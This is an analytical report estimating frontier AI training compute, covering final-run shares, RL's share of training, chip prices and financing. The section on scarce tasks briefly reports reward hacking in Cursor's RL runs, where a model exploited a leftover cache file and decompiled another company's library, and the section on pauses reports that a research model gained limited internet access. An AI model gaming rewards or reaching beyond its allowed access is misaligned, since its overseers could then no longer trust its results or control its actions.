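For example, a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second that runs at 25% utilisation performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. Pretraining with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours, which cost $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation in RL, so the same number of operations costs more.

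Neither the price nor the utilisation is known exactly, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values, using prices of roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour. In each repetition they applied a single price to all of a company's models, reasoning that prices depend mostly on the market. This is sensible because if every model had its own random price, the errors would partly cancel and the total would look more certain than it is.

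Final runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. That figure is too low because Denain and Wu could subtract the cost of training those models but not the cost of the research behind them. Z.ai's disclosure covers only fees to outside providers, not hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

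Companies behind the frontier might have higher shares, because they can skip many of the experiments by learning from the leaders' publications or training on the output of the leaders' models. MiniMax's share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Denain and Wu rightly leave the question open, since they have only three companies and wide error bars on each.

These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. The formula uses the share of spending because it starts with dollars and converts them to FLOP later. For OpenAI or Anthropic, 10% seems a reasonable central value, with a range of perhaps 5% to 20%.

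The share may be falling, because AI-driven research and development is a new use of research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) shows how the company allocated its compute in one week of July. AI-driven research and development took about 12% of research compute that week and safety work took about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned that the 6% does not measure its whole effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training does, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported.

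Neither figure gives the share for final runs, and a single week is a poor sample because a large run may or may not have been under way. The 12% is still informative. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. If AI agents take over more of the research, they will need more compute, which could come out of the budget for final runs. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if companies coordinate to slow down.

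### From dollars to FLOP

The table applies these shares to recent totals, on the assumptions that research takes half of all compute, final runs take a tenth of research compute, and 10²⁶ FLOP costs $200 million. Anthropic's total is the sum of the $3 billion and $6 billion that it reportedly spent in the first two quarters and the nearly $10 billion of the third.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 (planned) | Anthropic, January to September 2026 |
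|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $16 billion | $50 billion | $19 billion |
| Research | $8 billion | $25 billion | $9.5 billion |
| All final runs | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Physical compute of all final runs | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The last row covers every model the company trained for release in the period, so a forecaster still has to divide it among them. If the largest model takes half, OpenAI's biggest run of 2026 would use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one final run would account for 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of total spending.

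Nobody has published good evidence on the largest model's share, so that estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. The estimate of one tenth for final runs could be wrong by the same factor. Together with the smaller errors in total spending and the research share, these errors make the budget for one run uncertain by about a factor of three in either direction. This is the uncertainty for the current year, before applying any growth rate.

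### Nesov's estimates and Anthropic's disclosure

Vladimir Nesov, whose projections of model size appeared above, starts from chips instead of dollars. Nesov guessed that Anthropic used the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, running at 8-bit precision, for the later models in its Claude Opus 4 series. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at that precision. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 of them perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, which was Nesov's estimate for pretraining.

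At Nesov's ratio of 120 training tokens per active parameter, this budget of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model with 650 billion active parameters on 78 trillion tokens.

Nesov's projection for the largest model of each year rises from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. That is nearly fourfold growth a year until 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year afterward. A similar slowdown would follow from You's argument about the companies' share of world compute. The 2026 figure is high but not impossible, since it would use up OpenAI's whole budget for final runs in the table above.

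Sam McCandlish said that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that many took far less, and that the group included models that pushed the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This statement provided a rare test of training budget estimates.

In a reply to backslashN, Nesov took this to mean that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, were below 10²⁶. If so, the guess of 3 × 10²⁶ was at least three times too high. The true error is probably larger, because Nesov was estimating pretraining alone, while McCandlish's limit reportedly includes RL.

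Nesov then considered which assumptions could have produced a roughly fourfold error. One was the number format. If Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers, each H100 performed only half as many operations per second. Another was the ratio of tokens to parameters, which Nesov cut from 120 to 60. At the lower ratio, a model with 450 billion active parameters would train on 27 trillion tokens and take about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or the compute of about 25,000 H100s instead of 50,000.

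Nesov also revised a third assumption, about how efficiently chips run when they serve customers. Nesov had estimated the model's size partly from Anthropic's prices, because a token's price and the company's profit margin together imply what the token costs to produce. A smaller model's tokens should cost less, so if the model was smaller than Nesov had thought but its tokens cost the same, the chips must have been running less efficiently. Nesov had assumed they ran at 60% to 70% of their peak. A model half the size Nesov first estimated would have required about 30%, so Nesov settled on about 40% and a smaller reduction in size.

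The revised numbers fit the disclosure, but the old ones also fit everything Nesov knew before it, because errors in the estimated model size and chip efficiency had masked each other. An outsider's estimate that fits the evidence may therefore be one of several that do. Nesov similarly cut the estimate for Anthropic's next larger model from 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

The estimate from dollars works better here. It put the final runs Anthropic paid for in the first nine months of 2026 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. 机器之心 names at least eight Claude models from that year. An even split among eight would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. If one model used half the total, the other seven would average less than 4 × 10²⁵. Either way, most models stay below 10²⁶. This is only a loose check, since some of the eight probably share a pretraining run and Anthropic paid for part of the work in 2025.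 But it suggests that a forecaster can get the yearly budget about right and still overestimate a typical model's compute several times over by assuming that the model received most of the money.

McCandlish's statement gives no total for any model. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. McCandlish also didn't explain how to count the compute. Companies often keep training an existing model instead of starting again, and it is unclear whether each new version's total includes all the earlier training. Nesov suspects Opus 4.8 learned partly from the output of a larger model. If so, a full count might also include some of the larger model's compute.

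Anthropic also had a reason to publicise low numbers. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, and since June 2026 the company has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵. This may explain why McCandlish gave a limit rather than a list, though it doesn't make the statement false.

Anthropic had made a similar correction in 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", as the programmer Simon Willison recorded. It added that future models would be much bigger. At $200 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, $30 million buys 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So a typical 2026 Claude model could have used several times as much compute and still stayed under the limit, while Anthropic's total spending was growing fourfold a year.

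Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects this to continue. As research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even if it doesn't deliberately slow down. Kaplan adds that compute would still be perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and RL need huge amounts of it. If that's right, the fraction of compute used for one final run will keep falling, and forecasts that hold it constant will overestimate the run's budget.

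### Money, chips and time

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, someone has to invest nearly $400 billion in two years. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $40 billion in August 2026, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026).

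Companies close the gap by renting. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Another $15.2 billion of debt, partly guaranteed by Google, pays for five data centres.

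Investors arranged much of this in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But the large cloud companies were on track to be spending more on construction by the third quarter of 2026 than their operations bring in, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing, and lenders will want revenue to keep rising. If revenue stalled, the leases already signed would keep spending up for a while, and training would probably not be affected until around 2028 or later.

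Supply is a more immediate constraint. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. A month later, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them (summarised in its *AI scaling*). Chip rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Memory is a growing part of the problem, since it now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

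A shortage reduces the budget for a run because each dollar buys fewer operations and customers compete with researchers for the same chips. But supply can recover quickly. The total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, which is more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025.

Run length also limits the compute available for a single run, even when total compute keeps growing. Companies have lengthened the training runs of their largest models by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, which has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense and expects the largest models to reach that length around 2027. After that, companies would have to add chips faster to keep up the same growth.

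### Deliberate slowing

Since 2026, forecasters can no longer treat voluntary pauses as hypothetical. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its RL on August 18, 2026. From September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described that second pause and the controls it introduced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

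In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes a general pause but makes broader proposals. He wants a law that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment instead.

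The direct effect of such delays is small. At fourfold growth a year, compute increases by about 12% a month. If OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all growth while they lasted, its compute on any later date would be about 10% lower. On the same assumption, Anthropic's six-week delay would reduce its compute by about 15%, and a single wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce a developer's compute by 20% to 30%. These figures are too high, because builders keep installing chips during a pause. The next run starts later but may use more hardware, so a delay lowers the forecast for a calendar date but not necessarily the forecast for the next model.

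Repeated waits would slow growth more. Two 90-day stops every year would reduce fourfold growth to about twofold if growth stopped completely during them. That is an upper bound on the slowdown, since Amodei's proposal restricts how companies use a new model, not how many chips they buy. A government that blocked a run outright would have a much larger effect. A growth rate can't represent that, so a forecaster can handle it better as a separate scenario with its own probability.

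Some limits could even increase RL compute. Kaplan recounts a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and that none of them cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. According to 机器之心, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to train smaller, cheaper models much harder with RL. Under such a limit, total training compute might grow more slowly while RL compute grew faster.

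## Estimating the share that goes to reinforcement learning

The RL share has changed faster than any other factor in the formula. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). By early 2026, at least one company was using more compute after pretraining than pretraining its base model had taken. Leading developers seldom give exact figures, so forecasters have to work from remarks in announcements, and their estimates depend heavily on how they interpret those remarks.

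### What companies have disclosed

DeepSeek has published more about this split than most developers. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training of V3, of which post-training took 5,000, or 0.2%. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including both RL and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The RL run for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described a month later, took about 100,000 chip-hours. That is 3.5% of the chip time for V3 and R1-Zero together but only about 0.3% of the operations, because the chips ran far below their peak speed during the RL run. By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

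Two other early figures come from Josh You's May 2025 article for Epoch AI. Nvidia had reported 140,000 chip-hours of RL for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Josh You converted to about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.4% of what Meta had used to pretrain the original Llama model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through only 90 RL steps, with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems per step, which comes to less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute. Both models had first learned to imitate reasoning written by other models (DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini), so they may have needed little RL of their own, which makes them poor evidence about companies at the frontier.

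The only number OpenAI has disclosed is the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, pretraining compute stayed fixed while RL compute grew, and o3's RL share can be calculated from o1's, which has to be guessed. If o1's RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, o3's used 10%, or 9% of the total. If o1's used 5%, o3's used 50%, or 33% of the total.

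A company can also raise the share without any extra RL by shrinking pretraining. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers for GPT-4.5 of about $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance, which would raise post-training's share from 1% to 9%.

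In July 2025, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced an RL run "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that the company had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. The most natural reading of "pretraining scale" is that RL took about as much chip time as pretraining, which would probably mean fewer operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed in RL and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints, equal chip time gives RL a third of the operations. At the extremes, RL's share is 13% or 57%.

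Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, though it warns that xAI's statements are often vague. If half of that went to RL, xAI spent about $245 million on it, only six months after Dario Amodei said companies were working toward RL budgets of that size.

The highest shares come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and trains its own models for it. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as before, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's launch graphic for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, attributed about 85% of total compute to Cursor's own additional training and RL. That 85% includes further pretraining on code, so the RL share is lower.

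| Model | Date | Share of the total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | Perhaps 1% to 5% | Inferred, with a guessed starting value |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% of chip time, all post-training | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 0.3% of FLOP, 3.5% of chip time | Estimated from disclosed settings and cost |
| o3 | 2025 | Perhaps 9% to 33% | Inferred from o1 and a disclosed tenfold increase |
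| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 2025 | 0.4% of FLOP | Estimated from disclosed chip-hours |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 2025 | Under 0.01% of FLOP | Estimated from disclosed settings |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Half of chip time, a third of FLOP | Inferred from "at pretraining scale" |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 9% of cost, all post-training | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | Early 2026 | Over 50% of compute, all post-training | Disclosed |
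| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Under 85% of compute | Upper limit from a disclosed figure |

Cursor is a special case because it starts from models that others have pretrained. Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so nearly all the compute that Cursor pays for comes after the original pretraining. Cursor's next model may well have a lower RL share. *Introducing Composer 2.5* mentions a much larger model that the company is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

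Companies also split RL across models they never release. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes using RL to train three specialists, one for science and mathematics, one for programming, and one for helpfulness and safety. The company then trained a single model to imitate all three and finished with a short RL stage. Counting only that last stage would miss nearly all of the RL behind the model. DeepSeek built V3.2 in a similar way.

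The RL share is also ambiguous when a company reuses a pretrained model. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute to pretrain a model, then trains three successive models from it with 50 units of RL each. If each model's total includes the pretraining, its RL share is 33%. But the company has used 150 of its 250 units for RL, or 60%. Because the formula starts from a yearly budget, a forecaster who applied the 33% share to that budget would underestimate the company's RL compute by almost half.

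### Josh You's forecast and its outcome

In May 2025, Josh You forecast that RL compute would catch up with total training compute "perhaps within a year" and then slow down. At the growth rates in the earlier example (tenfold every four months for RL, fourfold a year for the total) and with a start at 1%, the RL share after t months is

share = 1% × 10^(t/4) ÷ 4^(t/12)

RL compute grows 1.78-fold a month and total compute 1.12-fold, so RL's share grows 1.58-fold a month. At that rate, the share would reach 6% after four months, 40% after eight and 100% after ten. The model needs some pretraining, so the share can't reach 100%, and growth in RL compute has to slow before month ten.

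The date when RL compute catches up and its growth slows depends little on where it starts. If RL starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, it catches up only five months later. To gauge o1's RL compute, Josh You relied mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, about 20% of V3's pretraining, which turned out to be 60 to 100 times too high. Correcting it makes the date nine or ten months later, so the error matters much less for this forecast than for an estimate of current RL compute.

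Grok 4 came out two months after the forecast. If its RL really took as much chip time as its pretraining, xAI reached that level sooner than Josh You expected. In June 2025 SemiAnalysis still described RL spending as generally small next to pretraining, so xAI may have been unusual. RL's share of Cursor's training compute passed half within the year.

DeepSeek increased its post-training more slowly. All the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as V3 itself, and eleven months later the company put post-training at "exceeding 10%" of the pretraining cost. The share may have little more than doubled. DeepSeek listed insufficient post-training compute as one of the main weaknesses of open models, which suggests it believed closed developers were spending more.

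The slowdown must have happened by now, though nobody outside the companies knows when. At tenfold every four months, RL compute would have grown about 56,000-fold between May 2025 and December 2026. Starting from Llama-Nemotron's 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, an RL run would now use 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about 17 times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for all of Grok 4's training, the largest run it knew of. It is also more than six times the compute OpenAI could buy with the budget estimated earlier for all its final runs of 2026.

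Josh You predicted that RL compute would by now be growing at the same rate as the total. This is harder to check, because it would require several years of RL figures from one company.

### What split would be best

A forecaster can also ask how a company should divide its compute, assuming that companies will move toward the best split as they learn more. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They used small models that play chess because testing many splits with large language models would take far too much compute.

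The models first learned to predict moves from human games, as a language model learns to predict text. They then imitated examples of reasoning, which were possible continuations of the game written out as moves. Finally, they practised chess puzzles by RL, earning a reward of 1 for finding every correct move in a puzzle and 0 otherwise. Shen and colleagues ran RL on 36 models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, pretrained on different numbers of games. They counted 10 FLOP per parameter per token in RL, the basic 8 plus 2 for a reference model.

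Pretraining turned out to affect RL in two ways. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after a given amount of RL. Models that had trained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues combined the two effects in a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the fraction of puzzles that the model solves on its first try, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the RL compute in FLOP. The function f gives R after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL and rises as L falls. The function g gives the increase in R from each tenfold increase in C. It rises with the logarithm of T and, more weakly, with the logarithm of N.

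To find the best split, they tried about 400 ways of dividing each of 260 total budgets, for 13 model sizes. They predicted the pretraining loss for each split with an ordinary scaling law and put the result into the joint law. The predicted best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% where a 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was. The actual runs showed the same trend. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew.

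A little calculus makes these percentages easier to interpret. At the best split, moving one FLOP from pretraining to RL makes no difference to the score. The gain from one more FLOP in a stage is proportional to the gain from a tenfold increase in that stage, divided by the compute the stage already gets. Setting the two gains equal gives

**RL compute ÷ pretraining compute = gain from 10× more RL ÷ gain from 10× more pretraining**

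where both gains are the local rates at the current split. An RL share of 20% therefore means that a tenfold increase in RL is worth a quarter as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, and a share of 28% means that it is worth about 40% as much. The rule isn't specific to chess. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If that was right, companies that still used 100 times more compute for pretraining had a very strong reason to shift toward RL.

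The rule also applies to spending, but RL's share of spending can differ from its share of FLOP. If RL runs at half the utilisation of pretraining, each RL operation costs twice as much, so a company that spends 28% of its training budget on RL devotes only 16% of its training operations to it.

Shen and colleagues warn against treating their chess results as predictions for language models. Their models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, every puzzle had a single correct solution, and the largest compute budget they considered was 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. When they left out the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, compared with less than 2 when they left out any of the smaller sizes. The straight-line relation between score and log compute must also fail eventually, since scores can't exceed 100%.

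The best share also depends on what the company wants to improve. RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first try. But it did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 tries would succeed, and for that measure more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

Other studies give some support to the direction of this result. Shen and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and ran RL from 14 points during pretraining. Again, the checkpoints with lower loss did better after RL, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. According to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL in a commercial model.

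Neither result gives a best share for large models. Even in chess, the predicted score changes little near the best split, so a company loses little by choosing a nearby one. The best split is therefore a weak guide to what companies will do, because speed to market or the cost of serving customers could easily outweigh such a small loss.

### Too few good tasks and flawed rewards

A company can only use RL compute well if it has enough useful problems for the model to practise on. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and attempts of 20,000 tokens, 10²⁶ FLOP of RL compute is enough for about 6 billion attempts. At 128 attempts per problem, the number Microsoft AI used, that covers 49 million problems, counting repeats. DeepSeek made 85,000 prompts in more than 1,800 environments to train V3.2 as an agent. With a set of that size, the model would return to each problem nearly 600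 times.

If ten visits per problem were the useful limit, the company would need about 5 million problems. At the chip prices used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $200 million, so the problems would cost as much as the compute at about $40 each. That is very little for a realistic programming task with working software and reliable tests. With longer attempts of 200,000 tokens, the company would need only half a million problems for the same compute budget, and could pay $400 for each before they cost more than the compute.

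The company could make more attempts at each problem, but this helps only up to a point. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the compute budget and then levels off. Where it levels off depends on the model, the size of the problem set and the difficulty of the problems.

Problems also become less useful for training as the model improves. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group succeed in 85% of cases, and the algorithm learns nothing from those groups. Microsoft AI therefore had the model attempt each problem 16 times first, and dropped the problem if the model solved it less than 5% or more than 80% of the time. Cursor's model came to solve most of its training problems during the run, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as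 for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass.

Tasks like these can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task as intended. In one case the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled code to reconstruct another company's library. Cursor caught these cases with monitoring tools.

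Flawed rewards don't reduce physical compute. A training step takes just as many operations when it reinforces a trick that exploits the reward, so the formula counts them in full. The RL share falls only if the company notices the flaw and cuts the run short. Otherwise the loss appears later, when the model turns out to be less capable than expected for its compute.

xAI attributed part of Grok 4's scale-up to a "massive data collection effort" that extended its checkable tasks from mostly mathematics and code to many more fields. Josh You thought it highly uncertain how well RL would carry over to work that is harder to check. If it doesn't carry over well, companies will run short of good tasks sooner.

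### Calendar time

RL improves a model through a sequence of updates, each of which needs fresh attempts, so the time one attempt takes limits how many updates fit into a run. At 60 tokens per second, the speed *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives for DeepSeek-V3, an attempt of 128,000 tokens takes 36 minutes. If every update waits for one such attempt, a 90-day run fits about 3,600 updates.

Companies get around this by training the model while it is still generating attempts. Microsoft AI discarded only attempts that had started more than eight updates earlier. An attempt can then last as long as eight updates, so the run can fit in up to eight times as many updates. The table shows both cases for a 90-day run.

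| Tokens per attempt | Time per attempt | Updates if each one waits | Updates if attempts may be eight updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 36 minutes | 3,600 | 29,000 |
| 1 million | 4.6 hours | 470 | 3,700 |
| 10 million | 46 hours | 47 | 370 |

These figures leave out the time a model spends waiting for programs and tests to run. Microsoft AI took five training steps per update and needed thousands of steps, so it made at least several hundred updates. Attempts of a million tokens therefore fit into a 90-day run if the company tolerates some delay, but attempts of ten million tokens probably don't. Cursor's attempts can already span hundreds of thousands of tokens.

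Learning from old attempts can also make training unstable, because they come from an earlier version of the model. The longest attempts, usually at the hardest problems, are the most out of date when they finish. Partly for this reason, Microsoft AI used smaller training steps for long attempts. It also saved time by capping attempts at 8,000 tokens at first and doubling the cap in stages up to 128,000.

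Training specialist models in parallel can also use more compute in the same number of weeks, but time can still be a constraint. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model partly because extensive post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too long while competitors were catching up.

### A value for the formula

For a developer that pretrains its own models, a third seems a reasonable central estimate of RL's share of the final run's FLOP in late 2026, with a range of 10% to 60%. The central estimate deserves little weight because it rests mostly on one reading of a phrase about Grok 4. DeepSeek's disclosed figure of just over 9% supports the lower end, since it is a minimum but includes more than RL. Cursor's figures show that more than half is possible. Across this range, RL compute runs from about a third of the central estimate to about twice it.

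Changes in the share also affect how fast RL compute grows. The share rose from about 1% to perhaps a third in two years, which alone multiplied RL compute by about 33. It can only triple from here, whereas total training compute, at fourfold growth a year, triples in under ten months. A forecaster who extrapolates the growth in RL compute since 2024 should first remove the factor of 33, because the share can't rise that much again.

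## Estimating what hardware delivers during reinforcement learning

Two factors in the formula convert dollars into operations: the peak FLOP that a dollar of chip time buys, and utilisation, the fraction of that peak that the workload achieves. A forecaster can estimate peak FLOP per dollar to within about a factor of two from public prices. Utilisation is harder, because chips spend much of an RL run waiting for data, and companies rarely publish how much.

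### Peak FLOP per dollar

For a rented chip, the calculation is

**peak FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × 3,600 ÷ price per hour**

Nvidia's H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in BF16, a common number format. At $2 an hour, a dollar buys 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Over four years of constant use, that comes to 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 2.7 times the rental figure. But the $26,000 doesn't cover the server, network, building or electricity, so a forecaster who used it alone would overestimate how much compute an owner gets per dollar.

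The cost of a whole data centre gives a fairer estimate of lifetime cost. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and can run roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's next-generation GB200 chips. Spread over five years, the construction cost is about $2.20 per chip-hour, or $2.30 with electricity. A GB200 performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in BF16, so a dollar buys 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, excluding interest and profit.

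A GB200 offers 1.76 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as an H100, but renters did not get that gain. According to the technology site Digital Citizen, an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January 2026, and a B200, a close relative of the GB200, for just under $5. At those rates, a dollar bought 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the H100 and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ on the B200. This is consistent with SemiAnalysis' remark in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that H100s can still be the best value for training, while large models run best for customers on the newest systems.

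### The trend, and the rents of 2026

Since 2023, performance per dollar of chip spending has grown by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that figure in November 2026. Redwood Research used a lower rate, 35%, in 2025. Over five years, performance per dollar would grow by a factor of 7.3 at 49% a year and 4.5 at 35%.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. Another jump may follow, since Nvidia's Rubin chips are now shipping. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the company plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

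The average also leaves out large differences between companies. Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar. That figure uses Epoch AI's price for the chip, which is what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google gets that price when it trains its own models, but a customer who rents the chip also pays Google's margin.

H100 rents rose in 2026, although most people in the market had expected them to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Demand from AI agents and image and video generation used up the spare capacity. Memory prices also rose so fast that server makers raised their own prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters.

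| Date | Price measure | Dollars per hour | Peak BF16 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| October 2026 | H100, actual transactions | 2.74 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| October 2026 | H100, median advertised rate | 3.53 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| November 2026 | B200, implied rental price | 9.52 | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ |

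The first two prices come from SemiAnalysis. The October 2026 figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the last from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Advertised rates are the least useful for forecasting because providers rarely update them and most large customers negotiate privately.

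If H100 rents had followed the 49% trend, they would have fallen from $1.70 to about $1.14 by October 2026. The transaction price was 2.4 times that, though the ratio is approximate because the two prices come from different indices. *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said on the company's November earnings call that customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price, and that rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch.

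Purchase prices and rents can diverge like this because a shortage raises what a chip's owner can charge without changing what the owner paid. AI companies pay the higher rents only after a delay, since they mostly sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time. But a company whose compute grows fourfold a year gets most of its capacity from recent contracts, so old ones don't protect it for long.

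A forecaster should therefore start from current rents and treat the 49% as a long-run growth rate. If the shortage ends, rents could fall back toward cost, which would add a one-off gain of perhaps a factor of two.

### Number formats

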